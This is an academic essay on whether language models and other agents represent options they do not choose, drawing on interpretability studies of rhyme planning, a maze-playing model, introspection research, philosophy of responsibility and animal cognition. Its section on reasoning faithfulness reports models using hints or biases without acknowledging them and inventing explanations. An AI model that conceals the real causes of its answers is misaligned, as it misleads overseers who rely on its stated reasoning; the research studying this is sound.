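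Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what models encode at the line break with what they use. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe at the next token. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing them at the best layer made the second line take the new rhyme 63% of the time. Replacing them at every layer at once produced the new rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but at most 7% of the time in each of the other 13 models. Those models mostly relied on the rhyme word itself. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is imprecise, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large to be due to chance.

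In most of these models, the information at the line break is therefore present but unused, like the robot's tag in the log. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object to relying on probes for the same reason. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the model would not need to plan. They say a model plans only if it has a state that both causes a later word and shapes the words leading up to it.

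They found such states in simple cases. When Qwen-3 14B completes "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" become active and help the model write "an" instead of "a". Suppressing these features made "an" less likely. Smaller models often chose the wrong article, although those with four and eight billion parameters had some of the same mechanism.

The results for couplets were weaker. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes. To test whether the model had written its second line to lead to the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the new line and the original one, then had the model complete each while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the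 new line didn't lead to the rhyme any better than the original did. The models seem to write most of the line with little planning, then use the rhyme sound from the first line as they near the end.

Maar and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, and found that models, including the Qwen3 models, filled the gap with the original rhyme sound more often than chance. The results could both hold if only the last few words prepare for the rhyme. A line that ends "in the" makes "night" a likely next word, and Hanna and Ameisen found a few features for particular words that were active shortly before such phrases.

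*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) claimed to replicate the Claude 3.5 Haiku result in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, reporting that a change at a single position in the text could redirect them to a new rhyme. According to a correction in July 2026, changes at the line break have no effect in these models. The position that matters is the last token before the rhyme, when the rhyme is the next word, so the result covers an even shorter distance than the one in Haiku.

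### Two options or one cue

Even in Claude 3.5 Haiku, two active features don't necessarily mean that the model represents two options. The model might represent a single cue, such as "a word that sounds like grab it", which the transcoder splits into "rabbit" and "habit" because it has a feature for each. Similarly, a person with a word on the tip of her tongue may know how it ends without having any particular word in mind.

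The single-cue reading fits many of the public models. In the Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found separate features for the vowel and the final consonant of a rhyme. A state for the sound "-ight" matches "night", "light" and "sight" equally well, so it concerns a type of ending rather than a particular word.

It explains less about Claude 3.5 Haiku, because a cue about sound alone would not promote "like a", which suits a rabbit much better than a habit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead wrote "a powerful", which prepares for "habit" specifically. At least two parts of the model's state at the line break can therefore have separate effects. This is a single example, though, and the model wrote the new line only after its first choice was suppressed. "Habit" may have competed with "rabbit" all along, or it may have had no influence until then.

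The evidence for the content requirement is still quite strong. The "green" feature plausibly meets Ward's standard for a directive state, since it led to the same last word through different lines in different poems. But the feature is also active when the word "green" merely appears in a text, so it may represent only the word and serve as a plan because it is active at the line break. One of the successes Lindsey and colleagues list for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature is partly about the animal.

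Whether the candidates meet the outcome requirement depends on what counts as the option. If the option is ending the line with "habit", nothing in these experiments indicates that the model represents what would follow, such as whether the line would make sense. If the option is starting the line with "His hunger was a powerful", the model has some information about an outcome, namely that the line would end with "habit". "Rabbit", which the model selected, clearly meets the use requirement. The experiment shows "habit" having an influence only after "rabbit" is removed.

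The evidence for availability is weaker. The model can end a line with any word, rhyming or not, so a candidate's activity may indicate only that the word suits the poem, and not that the model can write it. The feature for "green" also responds to the word in other people's texts, so it does not by itself represent an ending as one that this model could write.

The rejected rhyme remains available longer than the Sokoban agent's losing route, which the network suppresses within a few moves, because a transformer does not overwrite its activations at earlier tokens as it generates new ones. When Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches "starving", later computations can still read the state for "habit" at the line break, although nobody has shown that they do.

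## Language models that state what they could do

Researchers had to examine activations to find the Sokoban agent's losing route and the unused rhyme "habit". A language model can also write its options down. Suppose a model is moving a character through a maze drawn in text and writes, before moving, "I could go up or right. I'll go right." If a person wrote this, it would be good evidence that she had thought of going up.

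When a language model writes "I could go up," the sentence does not show whether going up played any part in the computation behind the model's choice, or whether writing the sentence influenced that choice. It also does not show whether "I could" is about this particular model or just repeats how people talk when they make decisions.

A model may compare two moves without mentioning it, or it may mention two moves because people usually do. Even an inaccurate report becomes part of the model's input, so listing a move for no good reason may lead the model to make that move.

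### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this text reflects the computation behind the answer, researchers can add something that might influence the model, such as a hint that the answer to an exam question is C, then check whether the model switches to C and mentions the hint in its reasoning. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, models used such hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. The survey also covers earlier work by Turpin and colleagues, in which models usually gave other reasons for biased answers without mentioning the bias.

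These results concern causes that a model leaves out. When a model lists its options, it may also include something that was never a cause. Suppose a manager hires her nephew because he is family, then writes a report that compares him with the other applicant and omits the real reason. She may have seriously considered the other applicant, or she may have invented the comparison afterwards, and finding the omission does not show which. To find out whether a listed option played any part in the model's choice, a researcher needs some measure of the option itself.

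### A value for every move

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such measures for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model played a game in which a character had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The maze was a nine-by-nine grid with 39 squares the character could stand on. At every step, the model saw the whole grid as text, wrote its reasoning and chose left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 of these decisions.

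They trained probes to read three things from the activations: the character's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together, the probes gave a probability for each possible state of the game, which the researchers treated as the model's beliefs. They then worked backwards from the model's moves to how much it seemed to value each state, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. The value of a state s is a weighted sum of activations:

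g(s) = θ · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the average of the activations recorded whenever the game was in state s, and θ is a set of weights. A move's score is the value of the state it leads to, and a softmax over the four scores gives each move a predicted probability. The researchers fitted θ to make these probabilities match the model's moves as closely as possible. They did this twice, once using activations from the end of the prompt and the moves the model made when it had to answer immediately, and once using activations from the end of the reasoning and the moves it made after reasoning.

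Okcu and colleagues use the beliefs and values to calculate the belief–action gap, the expected value the model gives up by making its move instead of the best available move, given its estimated beliefs. In an example from the paper, going right has an expected value of 2.47 and going up has 3.95, so a model that goes right has a gap of 1.48. If the model could find out exactly which state it was in before choosing, its expected value would be 5.34, which is 1.39 more than going up without that knowledge.

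| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the exact state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Sum of the two | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty about the state (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring the model's moves closer to its own preferences without improving its representation of the maze.

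Part of the drop in the gap may come from the blurring. Suppose the probes assign all their probability to a square where going up is worth 4 and going right is worth nothing. If the model goes right, the gap is 4. If the probes instead split their probability equally between this square and one where the values are reversed, both moves have an expected value of 2 and the gap is zero, although the model has made the same move. In the experiment, the probe identified the exact position in 34.8% of new states before the reasoning and 13.1% after it. This doesn't show that the model lost the position, because the whole grid was still in its prompt.

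The value models are also not very accurate. They correctly predicted 29.2% of the moves in new positions before the reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a separate test in a four-room maze, training the value model on the best possible moves instead of the language model's own raised accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations therefore contain enough information to rank moves well, but the language model does not reliably choose the highest-ranked move.

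Even a perfect value model of this kind would not show that the language model had considered going up. The value of going up comes from activations when the character was already on the square above, not from when the model chose to go right. Similarly, someone could estimate how much a diner likes fish from the evenings when she ate it, and compare that with how much she likes steak. This might predict her orders very well, even if she never noticed the fish on tonight's menu.

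### When the choice settles

To learn more about the moment of choice, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points in 1,276 decisions, made it answer and recorded the probability of each move. The move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. On average, the most probable move changed six times before it settled.

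So the model would have made different moves if forced to answer at different points. This is better evidence that it had several candidate moves than a list in its text would be, but it is still evidence about dispositions. A loaded die would also favour different faces at different times if someone kept shifting the lead inside it. The forced answers do not show whether the model represented where each move led, and neither do resampling studies.

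The most probable move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence announcing the move, and in all but one the move had settled before that sentence, typically by about 523 tokens. A model that writes "I could go up or right" late in its reasoning may therefore be listing options after its most probable move has stopped changing. Boppana and colleagues found something similar on easy questions, where probes could detect the answer long before the text revealed it.

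The reasoning after the halfway point may still have affected the choice, though, so it should not all be dismissed as a performance. The researchers could identify when a choice settled only by looking back over the whole reasoning, and a choice that did not change might still have been open to change. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, it later preferred another move, at least for a while, 9% of the time. The choice settled before the reasoning mentioned any candidate move in only 37% of decisions, so the model was usually still undecided when it first wrote one down.

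### Whether the written words affect the choice

Okcu and colleagues edited the model's reasoning to see what the text contributes. At selected points, they added a sentence in which the model appears to double-check the grid and declares that the second most probable move is correct. They examined 201 cases in which this was not the move the model eventually made. The added sentence made the named move the most probable in every case where the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 0.95 or more. A similar sentence that named no move changed the most probable move in only 9.6% of cases.

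They also gave the model the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning from another, which had ended in a different move. The move that the borrowed reasoning had led to received an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning they borrowed. The model's original move for that prompt received only 0.13 to 0.17. Telling the model to disregard the borrowed reasoning hardly reduced the effect.

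So what this model writes strongly influences what it does. However, the added sentence is a claim that a move is correct, whereas "I could go up" is only a claim that a move is possible. The model might act on the first kind of claim but not the second, so the experiment does not show that listing an option makes any difference.

Reasoning borrowed from another position can also influence the model's choice, even though it seldom justifies a move in the current one. Such influence therefore does not meet the use requirement. In Millikan's terms, the text seems to work as a shopping list, which guides the choice, whether or not it is an accurate inventory of what the model has considered.

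Changing the activations had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random direction. The researchers also replaced all the activations over the last twelve tokens of the reasoning with those from another decision. At the best layer they tried, the choice followed the replacement 20.8% of the time. But the reasoning for a typical decision was about 1,480 tokens long, and the model still had access to the rest of it. Okcu and colleagues accept that their results show only that these edits do not reliably control the choice, not that the activations go unused.

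### Knowing what is within reach

An agent that writes "I could go up" may also be wrong about whether it can. Okcu and colleagues tested this by asking the model about its surroundings in separate runs. In 33 positions associated with failures, the model correctly answered 93.9% of questions about whether a wall was next to the character. Its accuracy was 67.4% on whether the key was next to the character, but rose to 97.0% when the researchers took the most common of ten answers.

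In three decisions, the model walked into a wall even though it answered correctly when asked whether that direction was blocked. It may have had a state that marked the move as closed when it chose and failed to use it, or it may have worked out the answer only when the researchers asked. Similarly, a driver can head for a closed bridge out of habit, yet immediately say it is closed if a passenger asks. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, and the researchers were looking for failures.

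A larger set of answers suggests that changes in the model's preferred move had little to do with how it represented the maze. Okcu and colleagues asked the model about four neighbouring squares, the key and the door at successive points in its reasoning. Of the 682 changes in preferred move they recorded, only 14 coincided with any of the six answers becoming right or wrong.

These questions also require no self-knowledge. The character is a letter on a grid, and any reader of the grid can work out which way the letter can move. "I could" is more clearly about the model itself when it concerns an ability that differs between models, such as answering a particular question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reviews several studies of this kind of self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities larger models gave their answers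 were reasonably well calibrated if the questions had the right format. (About 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 70% are right.) They also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer.

Some of this knowledge may depend on a dedicated internal state. Lindsey and colleagues also found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that registers whether a person or thing is known to the model. It seems to operate separately from the mechanism that retrieves facts about them. This comes close to meeting the availability requirement, because the state can register "known" when the facts are missing, and the model may then try to answer a question that it cannot. But the state might register only that a name is familiar, which doesn't show what the model can do, just as recognizing a face doesn't show that one can remember the person's name.

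### Predicting one's own choices

If "I could" draws on information only the model can access, the model should predict its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence. Binder and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained another to make the same predictions from records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately. Without such training, most models' predictions matched their own behaviour about as well as they matched another model's. Only GPT-4o did better than always guessing the most common answer, and the margin was small.

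Song and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation for such results. As Lindsey summarizes their argument, a model is better at predicting models that resemble it, and no model resembles it more than itself. They found that models had no further advantage when predicting themselves. Similarly, a woman might predict her twin sister's choices unusually well without any access to her sister's mind.

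Song and colleagues also asked models about language, including whether sentences were grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. If the answers had drawn on the model's own probabilities, they should have matched those best. The result bears on unchosen options because a model assigns a probability to every sentence it might write, including those it does not write. A defender could reply that grammar is a poor test, since a model can judge it from what grammar books say.

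*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes as a general standard that a model has privileged access to its internal state only if it can report on that state better than another model given the same prompt and text. One experiment compares how well models judge the temperature used to generate their own sentences and those of other models. This is a demanding test because the network can detect its temperature only from the words the sampler picked, which other models can also read.

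Laine and colleagues tested something closer to the statement "I could do A or B; I will do A". According to Lindsey, they gave models scenarios in which two rules applied equally well and asked which rule the model would follow. Every model they tested did only slightly better than chance. These models could therefore barely predict their own choice when nothing in the prompt favoured either option.

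Models can describe themselves better when training has given them a strong tendency. Lindsey describes a study in which models trained to take risks then described themselves as risk-seeking. In another study, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices using randomly generated weights for each feature of an item. The models could report these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

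This is real self-knowledge, but only of a differential disposition. A man may know that he always rents the cheapest flat he sees without having noticed the more expensive one across the street. A model that can accurately report its weights could use them to evaluate an item it rejects, but the report doesn't show that it did so when it chose.

### Injected thoughts and accidental words

Most of these studies compared what models wrote with how they behaved. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, instead changed the activations of several Claude models and tested whether their reports about themselves changed too. He obtained a pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording the model's activations when someone asked about dust and subtracting its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it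 noticed anything.

With the injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and then correctly identified the word about 20% of the time. The report had to come before any mention of the word, because a model that first wrote "dust" could infer from its own text that something was wrong. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never reported an injected thought. Lindsey also found that the injected patterns did not make the model more inclined to answer yes to unrelated questions.

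The injections were artificial, and the model failed most of the time. Lindsey also warns that the mechanism could be shallow and that models may invent much of the detail they add about their experience. Still, these results show that a model's description of its internal state can depend on that state. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the two most capable models he tested, did best, so later models may do better.

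In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a certain sentence, but filled in the reply himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up an explanation. Adding the pattern after the reply had no such effect.

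Here, whether a model treats an output as its own seems to depend partly on its earlier activations. It can be wrong, as when it treats a word that Lindsey inserted as its own. That is some evidence of a first-person representation, meaning one that represents something as concerning oneself. But the mechanism may only compare the word with the earlier activations and register a mismatch. A reader does much the same when noticing that a word doesn't fit the previous line of a poem someone else wrote.

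The experiment is also about the word that appeared. The model did not have to identify any other word that it could have said.

### Awareness of one's own act

Some philosophers think that first-person representation is the main obstacle to holding machines responsible. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, go through the usual conditions on moral responsibility and ask which of them an AI system could not meet. (The journal corrected the article's list of authors in a notice of April 2021, and one online version credits Sebastián alone.)

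They find nothing that would in principle prevent a machine from meeting the control condition. On the view they adopt, an agent controls what it does if it can recognize reasons for and against an act and respond to them. A machine would not need a special sensor for moral facts to recognize these reasons. People can tell that a swimmer needs help by the waving arms and shouting, which a machine can also detect.

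The epistemic condition requires belief, which Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller describe as taking something to be true. This means being able to draw inferences from it, report it sincerely and act on it. They use Shea's account to argue that machines can have representations, and they do not think that responsibility requires felt experience. Following Levy's later work, they hold that an agent needs information that it can easily retrieve for reasoning and that guides what it does.

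They then consider what the agent must be aware of. They see no difficulty with awareness of consequences or alternatives, because existing systems already predict what would follow from buying or selling a stock. They think a machine could also represent whether an act is right or wrong, by applying a learned rule that assigns a moral value to each act in its circumstances. They think the hard part is awareness of the act itself, because the agent must be aware of it as its own.

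Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller give the example of Marta, who knows that people with COVID-19 should stay at home. She takes a test that changes the colour of an infected person's nose, but bad lighting hides the change, and she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If she does not realize that the neighbour means her, she now knows what Marta is doing without knowing that she herself is doing it. They think that she is not responsible for going out while infected.

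More ordinary information would not necessarily help. In an example adapted from an argument by David Lewis, two robots, one talking and one beeping, both know every fact about their surroundings that one could write in a book. Each knows that one robot is talking and the other is beeping, but may not know which robot it is. Giving each robot a name or an internal label would not help, because it would still have to know that the label referred to itself.

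Some philosophers explain first-person representation by conscious experience. If they are right, we cannot tell whether a machine could be responsible without knowing whether it could be conscious. Others, including Sebastián in earlier work, try to explain it without consciousness. His account appeals to self-maintenance, the way living things act to keep themselves going, and he and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine could not maintain itself. Farina (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness*, suggests that a minimal requirement is a sense of ownership, which people usually associate with a living body. Other philosophers deny that first-person representation is a special kind of representation. If they are right, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller say, the widespread reluctance to hold machines responsible is unjustified.

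### From the act done to the act not done

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller apply the first-person requirement to the act an agent performs, and treat awareness of alternatives as comparatively easy. But their example also works for alternatives. Suppose the neighbour also shouts that Marta could watch the film at home. If Marta does not realize that he is talking about her, she learns that watching it at home is open to Marta without learning that it is open to her. She therefore lacks the belief about herself that Levy's condition requires.

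A program that predicts the results of buying and selling a stock may also meet the content, outcome and use requirements but not the ownership requirement, because its predictions could describe what would happen if anyone placed the order. To meet that requirement, the program would have to represent buying and selling as things it can do.

A defender could reply that this adds no new difficulty. Someone who asks "What shall I do?" already takes the decision to be hers, so she does not also have to think of each option as hers. Perry's weather example supports this. If the reply is right, a machine that could be aware of its acts as its own would need nothing more for its options to count as its own.

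The reply is persuasive for an agent that deliberates in this way, but less so for a system that recognizes its acts only after they happen. The Claude models in Lindsey's experiment seem to have compared a word that had already appeared with their earlier activations. This comparison is impossible for an act that never happens, so a system that relied only on it could recognize what it had done as its own without having any first-person state about what else it could have done.

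Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller hold that, to be blameworthy, an agent who does wrong need only have been aware of one permissible alternative, and that an agent who does right need not have been aware of any. To be blamed for writing a fake job reference, a chatbot would need to have been aware that it could refuse, but not of everything else it might have written.

Such a chatbot may well write "I could refuse", and Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller give such fluency some weight. They argue that GPT-3's conversations make it hard to deny that the model conveys linguistic meaning, and that such systems may therefore be able to express moral meaning through their actions. But the word "I" in a model's text could be the sort of label that they themselves argue is not enough for first-person awareness. A model can learn from human writing that "I could refuse" is a sensible thing to write before complying,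 whether or not it has any state that marks refusing as open to itself.

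## Tests that could tell a disposition from a represented option

Rats, apes and toddlers cannot tell psychologists what they think they could do, so psychologists design experiments in which a subject that represents an alternative should behave differently from one that doesn't. Several of these designs also apply to neural networks, where a researcher can read and change the activations as well.

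### Spoiling a reward away from the lever

The classic test is outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also got a second kind of food that did not depend on pressing. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the food they had earned, and a control group an aversion to the free food. Such aversions are usually created by making rats ill after they eat the food. Both groups could then press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. The rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than the control group.

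The lever had to be empty because, if pressing had still delivered the spoiled food, the rats could have learned from each delivery to press less, as the maze robot learned from its five wasted trips. The control group shows that an aversion to just any food is not enough to reduce pressing, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. If past rewards had only strengthened a tendency to press, the two groups should have pressed equally often. The rats therefore seem to have had a state that linked pressing to a particular food.

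Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing the lever after the food had lost its value. Many researchers conclude that long training produces a habit, in which the lever triggers the press regardless of the outcome. Two rats can thus press equally often before the devaluation, one because it represents the outcome and the other out of habit.

The experiment concerns the outcome of something the rat is already doing. To learn about an unchosen option, an experimenter has to change the value of an outcome that the subject is not pursuing. This is laborious with rats, because they largely learn a food's value by eating it, whereas an experimenter can tell a language model that the value has changed.

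### One hand or two

Another kind of test checks whether a creature can prepare for two possibilities at once. In 2016, Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf had children aged two to four try to catch a ball dropped into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. The experimenter secretly controlled which exit the ball came out of. A child who realizes the ball could come out of either exit can be sure of catching it by holding a hand under each. *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future outcomes* (Redshaw, Leamy and colleagues, 2018) reports that most four-year-olds in the 2016 study did this from the first of 12 trials onwards. All the two-year-olds and many of the three-year-olds covered only one exit on the first trial, and many of those who later covered both went back to covering one.

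To check whether the younger children just couldn't coordinate their hands, Redshaw and colleagues gave a second apparatus to 32 children aged about two and a half. It had two parallel tubes with a ball in each. The children were much more likely to cover both exits on this apparatus, although the movement was the same.

But over the two tasks, the children covered both exits in 546 of 768 trials. Even if they never missed an exit of the double tube, they must have covered both exits of the forked tube at least 42% of the time. The difference between the tubes also depended on which one the children tried first, so some of them may have carried a two-handed habit over from one tube to the other. A child can therefore cover both exits without having thought of both possibilities.

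Apes performed about as well as two-year-olds in the original study. Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024), in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, report that five of the 14 apes and monkeys in their experiments covered both exits at some point without training, but all five later went back to covering one.

Researchers disagree about whether the apes fail to see the two possibilities or fail to find the action that covers both. Lambert and Osvath tried to separate these explanations in *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes* (2018). According to Redshaw and Suddendorf, the chimpanzees in that study covered both of two parallel tubes in 24.4% of trials when a reward fell from each, but in only 3.4% when a single reward could fall from either. Redshaw and Suddendorf conclude that the difficulty is at least partly mental.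 But 24.4% is still a low rate, which suggests that chimpanzees find two-handed catching hard even when nothing is uncertain.

In *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2023) first taught 15 chimpanzees to steady two tilting platforms, each with food on it. A human competitor then dropped a stone through a tube to tip one platform and steal its food. A straight tube put only one platform at risk, while a forked tube could drop the stone on either. The chimpanzees held both platforms in 73% of trials with the forked tube and 49% with the straight one. When they held only one, they saved both pieces of food 86% of the time with the straight tube but only 47% with the forked tube, so they could tell where a stone from the straight tube would land.

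Redshaw and Suddendorf are not persuaded, because the chimpanzees held both platforms about half the time when they did not need to, and a tube with two exits may just have drawn their attention to both. A chimpanzee might also want the left food and the right food without thinking that the stone will fall on one side or the other. In *Invited Reply* (2024), Engelmann, Völter and colleagues accept the point about attention but answer the other objection with an earlier experiment, in which chimpanzees searched two boxes and stopped when they found food in the first.

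Newer results favour the apes, though they don't settle what the apes represent. Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues (*Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities*, 2026) tested 24 chimpanzees with a tube shaped like an upside-down U. Over half of the animals covered both ends on their own, though the researchers had expected pairs to share the ends between them. The chimpanzees had practised catching food from a straight tube, but not covering two ends at once. Elephants did less well. Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (*Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, 2025) gave 12 elephants a forked tube and found that one covered both openings, which was possible with a scooping movement of the trunk, in 89 of her 299 solo trials. No other elephant did so more than eight times alone.

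Failing to prepare for a possibility is weak evidence of failing to represent it. In *Future thinking*, Seed and Dickerson describe an older experiment in which a toy mouse could fall down either side of a forked slide. Most of the three- to five-year-olds put a mat under only one side, but they could still say where the mouse would have been if it had gone the other way.

The forked tube also differs from a choice because the child doesn't control where the ball comes out. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that thinking about what one can do may be more basic than thinking about what might happen. They point out that three-year-olds do better when they can choose between a container that certainly gives them the object they want and one that only might. If they are right, a creature could fail the forked-tube task and still represent its own options.

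### A guess treated as a fact

Leahy and Carey, in *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts* (2020), think that apes and children under about four usually simulate one outcome, treat it as fact, and revise it if it proves wrong. They call this a minimal representation of possibility. A modal representation marks an outcome as one that may or may not be the case.

Their account explains an odd result. An experimenter hides one sticker under one of two cups and another under a third cup. Only the third cup is certain to have a sticker. Chimpanzees (searching for food instead of stickers) and children under four choose it about half the time, which is better than the 33% expected by chance. Suppose a child guesses that the first sticker is under the left-hand cup and treats the guess as fact. She believes that two cups have stickers, and if she picks between them at random, she will choose the certain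 cup half the time.

Leahy and Carey also explain how probabilities could guide someone's behaviour without the person representing possibilities as such. Someone who has lost her keys may have seen them more often on the hall table than in the sugar bowl. She can draw a single guess in proportion to these frequencies, look there, and draw another guess if the keys aren't there. Over many searches, her behaviour follows a probability distribution, but she never has to hold two incompatible possibilities in mind. The maze robot's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 might work the same way, because drawing one turn from them does not require a state that marks both turns as open.

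Minimal representations do not work when someone has to consider several possibilities together. A waiter who has forgotten whether a customer wanted milk or cream can bring both, but only if he keeps both possibilities in mind. There is some evidence that chimpanzees can do something similar. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* reports that chimpanzees searching for one piece of food in two containers kept access to both only when they had not seen where the food went. An animal that treated its first guess as fact would have no reason to do this. But Engelmann and colleagues acknowledge that chimpanzees tested on a version of the cup task did not behave as if they were reasoning about possibilities.

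A child who covers both exits of a forked tube may not be distinguishing possible outcomes from impossible ones. In *Modal concepts*, Leahy and Carey point out that earlier experiments did not require children to make this distinction. A child who puts a hand under every opening she sees will catch the ball, but she would also guard an opening that the ball could not reach. A test for networks should therefore include unavailable actions as well as available ones.

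### Two doors

Suppose a language model controls a robot in a room with a red door and a blue door. The robot has learned that the red door leads to a copper box and the blue door to a silver one. Copper boxes hold 10 tokens, and silver and gold boxes hold 4. All the figures for this robot are invented. If it chooses by a softmax over values divided by α, as in the entropy formula, and α is 3, the log odds of choosing blue are (4 − 10)/3, or −2, so it goes through the blue door with probability 0.12.

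A researcher can change the value of the unchosen outcome through instruction alone. The robot reads "Silver boxes now hold 7 tokens", which mentions neither door, and it cannot try the blue door before the test. If the robot only has a tendency to go red, nothing connects the message with its choice. If it represents where the blue door leads and uses this information, the log odds of blue should rise to −1 and the probability to 0.27, although the robot would still usually go red.

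A third kind of robot has learned to associate the word "silver" with the blue door but does not represent where the door leads. The table gives an invented probability that each robot goes through the blue door.

| What the robot reads | Mere disposition | "Silver" linked to blue | Represented option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Silver boxes now hold 7 tokens | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
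| Silver boxes now hold 16 tokens | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gold boxes now hold 16 tokens | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Someone has swapped the two boxes, and silver boxes now hold 16 tokens | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The message about gold boxes serves the same purpose as the rats' free food, because there is no gold box behind either door. The last message distinguishes a robot that represents where the doors lead from one that only has an association. After the swap, the blue door leads to 10 tokens and the red door to 16, so choosing the blue door is again worse.

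A robot that passes the test can work out what the blue door offers once it has read the message, but it may not have done so before. The rats too may have recalled the food only when they saw the lever again. The robot's ability might be enough for a dispositional belief about the blue door, but not for an occurrent one. To find out whether the robot has a state about the blue door on an ordinary trip, the researcher would have to examine its activations on that trip.

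A small policy-gradient agent or a deep Q-network cannot read such messages. A researcher could instead train it with silver boxes in a place without doors, as the rats learned their aversion away from the lever. But this training changes weights that the network also uses elsewhere, so the score for the blue door might change for unrelated reasons. The researcher would need to train a second copy with gold boxes for comparison.

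**Closing an option.** Suppose the researcher padlocks the blue door. If the robot has only a disposition, its probability of going blue should stay at 0.12 until it has tried the door and failed. Training on padlocked doors could also lower this probability without giving the robot a separate state for whether a door is open. If the robot represents the door as an option, seeing the padlock should change a state that marks the door as open and reduce the probability of going blue to nearly zero.

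The choice alone is weak evidence, because the robot usually goes red anyway and would also avoid a door with an empty box behind it. Raising the reward distinguishes a door the robot marks as closed from one it has only given a low value. When the robot reads that silver boxes now hold 16 tokens, it should still ignore the first but may return to the second. The researcher could also replace the robot's state with the one it has in the same room without the padlock. The robot should then try the locked door 88% of the time.

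**Opening an action to another agent only.** The researcher replaces the padlock with a lock that opens only for a badge, and gives the badge to a second robot. After the message about 16 tokens, a robot with only a disposition still goes blue 12% of the time. A robot that represents the action as open, but not to whom, goes blue 88% of the time. A robot that represents which actions are open to itself should avoid the blue door but predict that the other robot will use it.

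The researcher should then swap the robots' badges, because a robot with a fixed rule such as "robot 1 cannot use blue doors" would pass the first part of the test but fail this one. The researcher could test a language model by telling it that another assistant can search the web but that it cannot, then reversing the roles. Passing would show that the system tracks which options belong to which agent. This might not satisfy Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, since a system could pass by matching labels.

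**Inducing a false belief.** Finally, the researcher tells the robot that the blue door is unlocked when it is locked. If the robot represents the door as an option, it should now have a state that wrongly marks the door as open. With 16 tokens at stake, it should try the door, find it locked and correct that state, without changing its estimate of what is in the silver box. If it then learns that someone has unlocked the door, it should return immediately. If the robot has only a disposition, the false message should make no difference. Any failed attempt would only weaken its tendency to choose the blue door, and learning that the door had been unlocked would not restore that tendency.

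It is just as useful to test the opposite error, in which the robot wrongly believes that an unlocked door is locked. The robot should then leave the door alone, just as Fanny gave in to a cigarette that she could have resisted. With either error, the robot's state should follow what it has been told, not whether the door is actually locked. The belief is what counts if Levy is right about blame.

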